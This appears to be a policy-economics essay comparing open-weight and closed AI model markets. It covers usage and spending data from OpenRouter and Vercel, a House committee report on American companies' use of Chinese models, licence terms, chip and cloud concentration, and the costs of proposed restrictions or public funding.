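The list prices of open and closed models have not converged. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models by The Stochastic Parrot, found that the typical closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the typical open one, and that this ratio had not measurably changed since 2023. Closed providers apparently still find customers willing to pay more.

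### What customers use and what they pay for

Customers have moved a great deal of work to open-weight models, but much less of their spending. The table uses data from OpenRouter and from Vercel, which runs a similar service.

| Source | Marketplace and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
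| Kitson | Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% |

The last row comes from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Total spending on the platform grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, and closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of it. Even if they had received all the spending in January, their revenue there would have grown about sixfold. Much of that growth may just reflect new customers joining OpenRouter, but open models have not stopped closed providers from selling more.

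The average price per million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 over the same months. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to caching, which gives customers a discount when a model reuses text it has already processed.

Token counts exaggerate how much useful work open models do. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, rereads its earlier instructions and results at every step. Agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of its requests. Spending figures understate it, because they leave out companies that run models on their own machines. Neither marketplace is typical. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the paid market in 2025, and its customers choose it partly because it makes switching easy.

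Much open-weight use depends on a few Chinese developers, who supply 83% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. In the week to 7 December, one DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the next nine models combined (OpenRouter, *LLM Rankings*). Chinese models also accounted for 60% or 63% of American businesses' token use on OpenRouter in July, depending on the estimate, compared with less than 10% a year earlier (eWeek, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, 2026).

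### What the House committees found

The joint report that two House committees published in November 2026 covers some of the use that marketplaces don't record. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They also received classified briefings and held private meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere disclosed about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor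 coding product, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the base model. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer, so their use would not have appeared in any sales figures.

The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading hosting site over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Download counts include automated repeats, so the share is only a rough guide to how many companies use the models.

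The House Select Committee on China was open about the political purpose of its investigation, titling its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. The two chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They call their three cases illustrative, and the cases cannot show how commonly American companies use Chinese models. DoorDash seems to have attracted attention because its co-founder, Andy Fang, had posted about its use of them. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has an equally obvious interest in the dispute. Its article *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes experts who call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it will raise American companies' costs.

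The committees' evidence for dependence is mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a phone company needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, while Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen if Alibaba disappeared. The committees' case is stronger for future models. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that licences are getting stricter and that Beijing has considered limiting access from abroad, so a company that builds its products around one Chinese developer's models may have to pay for the next version or do without it.

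### Why buyers still pay for closed models

In 2025, some customers paid more for models that scored worse. Nagle and Yue's clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00 per million tokens, while the open model Qwen 235B cost $0.18. Qwen answered 75% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1, and also did better on programming problems. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

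To estimate what such choices cost, Nagle and Yue looked for every closed model that had a cheaper and higher-scoring open alternative in the same week. They then calculated what customers would have saved by switching:

1. On OpenRouter, switching would have cut total spending by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%.
2. A survey-based estimate put the whole market for paid access to models at $35.1 billion in 2025.
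3. Applying the median saving to the whole market gives $24.8 billion a year.

The third step assumes that all customers resemble OpenRouter's, which Nagle and Yue acknowledge is a very strong assumption. Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the total also leaves out the cost of switching. Closed providers would presumably cut their prices before losing so much business, so customers might get part of the saving without switching.

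Buyers may have good reasons to pay more for closed models. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to one model's habits, or want an established supplier that it can sue. A closed model may also be more reliable in ways that standard tests miss. Other reasons are mistaken, such as some companies' belief that using an open model makes their data public. Running the model on their own servers keeps the data there. Nagle and Yue cannot tell how much each reason matters. To the extent that the reasons are good, the $24.8 billion is the price of something customers wanted.

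Later events suggest that quality mattered a good deal. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that large price differences had only a weak effect on demand. Open models had been cheap all along, but their share of tokens rose from 31% to 78% in the year to late November 2026. OpenRouter attributes this to open models becoming good enough to work as agents. If so, many buyers in 2025 were probably paying for a real difference in quality that the tests did not capture.

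Customers who want to save money may switch from a provider's most expensive model to a cheaper one from the same provider. On Vercel's service, nine in ten teams that used Fable 5 reduced their use of it in August, and more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic still received 64% of all spending on the service.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) likewise concludes that open models mainly put pressure on the price of the model itself. The large companies also sell software, data services and convenience, which open weights do not replace. But according to the paper, if a company earns most of its money from access to its models, its profits could shrink before it builds other advantages.

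### Licences can limit competition between hosts

Hosts can compete freely only if a model's licence allows it. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 allowed anyone to sell access to the model, though companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display its name. Kimi K3's licence is stricter. Hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have a combined revenue of more than $20 million a year, and this also applies to derivative models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

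Interconnected, a newsletter, calls that threshold "comically low" and writes that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore ask most large hosts for a share of their revenue, or refuse them. On the day the weights came out, seven hosts offered Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This is consistent with the idea that a licence can keep an open model's price above the cost of running it, but one day's prices are weak evidence because few hosts had enough chips ready for such a large model.

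### Chips, clouds and the supply of new models

Anyone who downloads open weights still needs access to chips to run them. The research firm Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over half of the cloud market (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026)). OpenRouter's list of hosts grew from 78 to 131 in a year, which is real competition. But a small host may rent its machines from one of those three companies, and the machines usually contain Nvidia chips.

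The researchers David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker have argued since 2023 that open AI can entrench large technology companies. Publishing a model lets outsiders study and build on it, they write, but does not give them the computing power, data and staff to make a comparable one. The large companies can use outsiders' improvements for free, set the technical standards everyone uses, and rent out the computers. They can also argue against regulation by describing themselves as open. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, credits Widder and colleagues with identifying this "openwashing" as a danger for projects that try to share AI more widely.

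Their argument explains a lot about who publishes models. Amazon, the largest cloud company, made the best American open-weight model, Ergo. Alibaba gives away Qwen and sells cloud services. Both Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot. The argument works less well for prices. A shop that pays $17 a day instead of $1,000 saves money even if part of the $17 goes to Amazon. Open weights seem to weaken companies that mainly sell models, such as Anthropic, and strengthen companies that sell the computing power to run them.

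New open models also come from a narrow range of sources. Nagle and Yue found that companies, rather than universities, non-profits or volunteers, had made every heavily used model in their data, whether open or closed. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a developer. Developers who publish anyway must expect a later reward, such as a larger market for their other products.

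Moonshot's annualised revenue exceeded $200 million in May 2026, but the company had just raised $2 billion from investors. The House committees say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, considers such support likely but probably impossible to measure fully. Artzi adds that if the allegations of distillation are true, closed developers have in effect paid part of the cost of open models.

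Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that China is using state policy and capital to kill competition. A company that uses low prices to drive out rivals normally plans to raise prices later. This is harder with an open-weight model, because other hosts can keep selling the version they have. Moonshot or DeepSeek could charge more only for new models, and only if no one else was publishing equally good ones by then.

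A developer can stop publishing weights whenever its strategy changes. OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model but later kept GPT-3 closed, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. If the leading Chinese developers also stopped publishing, the existing open models would still limit what closed providers could charge for today's routine work. But closed models would keep improving, and *v* in the formula above would grow with each release.

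### Who would pay for a restriction

Whether a restriction protects established companies depends on what it restricts.

| Measure | Who pays | Who gains commercially |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models | Companies that use or host them, and their customers | Closed providers and American open-weight developers |
| Required testing above a size threshold | Large developers, or taxpayers if the government runs the tests | Closed providers, if open models fail more often |
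| Controls on selling chips to China | Chip makers, Chinese developers and, later, users of Chinese models | Closed providers and other buyers of chips |

A ban on open models would be the most direct protection for large providers, as Amodei acknowledges. Nagle and Yue estimated what users would have paid in 2025 if every open model had disappeared and users had switched to the cheapest closed model of equal quality. Total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, because few people used open models then and closed providers also offered cheap models.

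The cost would be higher now. If OpenRouter's customers used as many tokens as they did in late November but paid the average closed-model price for all of them, their total bill would more than triple. That is an upper limit at current prices, since customers would choose cheaper closed models or use fewer tokens. But neither calculation includes the price increases that closed providers might make once their open competitors were gone.

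Brookings compares a ban to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it argues raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese carmakers took over markets abroad. The comparison fits Airbnb, which would have to comply, but not a hobbyist, because customs officers can't stop a download the way they can stop a car. A ban would therefore mostly burden established companies and their customers.

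Just Security estimates that regular government testing would cost $60 million a year, less than 0.2% of the $35.1 billion market. A size threshold would spare small developers this cost, but not Meta. Meta would find it harder to recover the cost than a closed developer would, because other hosts can also sell access to its model.

The waiting time could matter more than the fee. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after a comparable closed model came out. If only open models had to wait 90 days for their tests, the lag would grow to 154 days, and closed providers could charge extra for their lead throughout that time. If closed models also had to wait 90 days before launch, the lag would stay at about 64 days. A rule that covers both kinds of model therefore favours closed providers much less than one that covers only the publication of weights.

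The economic harm from chip controls is harder to see. Nvidia loses sales immediately, which may partly explain its opposition. Chinese developers then build weaker models or build them later, and because they supply most of the open-weight models people use, customers everywhere eventually have less choice. Over several years, chip controls might help Anthropic's business more than testing would, because they affect every future Chinese model. The security argument for the controls may still hold, but a government should weigh the loss of competition against it.

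### The accusation of regulatory capture

David Sacks has accused Anthropic and closed developers in general of seeking rules that suit themselves. In July 2026 he wrote that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", PPC Land reports. It also cites an unnamed source who told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies propose a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months.

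OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's two largest closed rivals, both signed the July letter, which is some evidence against the accusation that closed developers are jointly campaigning for a ban. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. But a company can support open weights in general and still want restrictions on Chinese rivals, as OpenAI did, according to the New York Times. Anthropic denies seeking a ban and points to the exemptions in its proposals.

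Opponents of restriction also have commercial interests. DoorDash, which runs Chinese models, and Vercel, which sells access to them, both signed the letter. Brookings warns that if a few closed providers dominate American AI, they will find it easier to shape the rules. A few dominant chip and cloud companies could gain similar influence.

A proposed rule is therefore better judged by whether it would bind the company proposing it, and whether someone independent would run the tests, than by the company's motives. Anthropic's testing proposal does reasonably well on both criteria, since it covers Anthropic's own models and requires an outside review. It does less well on a third, whether open-weight developers could realistically comply, because safeguards designed to keep working after a model's weights are published are not yet reliable.

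### Public money for open models

Governments could also preserve competition by funding open-weight models. The House committees want a national effort to build American ones. The signatories of the July letter broadly agree, and asked for help with computing power and data. Nagle told Eastwood that the United States might benefit from investing in models as well as data centres.

There are precedents on a smaller scale. Garrido-Merchán describes the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which give researchers access to publicly funded computers. The BigScience project used a public supercomputer to train an openly licensed language model in 2022.

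A serious programme would be affordable. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, so the $5 billion that Congress provided to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment would have covered about 23 years of that spending. Salaries would add to the cost, and computing budgets have grown since, but the programme would still cost far less than OpenAI or Anthropic spends.

Public funding would not remove the other concentrations of power. Much of the money would go to Nvidia and the cloud companies. Anyone could use the models without contributing, and Amazon could sell access to them. A later government could cancel the programme, just as a company can change its strategy. A publicly funded model that could write exploits would be as dangerous as a private one.

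Given the last problem, a public programme could pay to keep good models available for routine work, such as answering customers and summarising support calls. This work accounts for most of the savings in the examples above and does not need a frontier model, so the funded models could stay well below dangerous levels of ability. The programme would do little to lower the price of the most advanced models, where closed providers have the most market power.

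A government that wanted to fund a more capable model could make testing a condition of the grant. A developer that accepted public computing power would agree by contract to let outsiders test the model, and to keep the weights private if the model failed the tests. The government would probably not need a new licensing law, because the developer would be free to refuse the grant. The conditions would not apply to Moonshot or Meta unless they accepted a grant.
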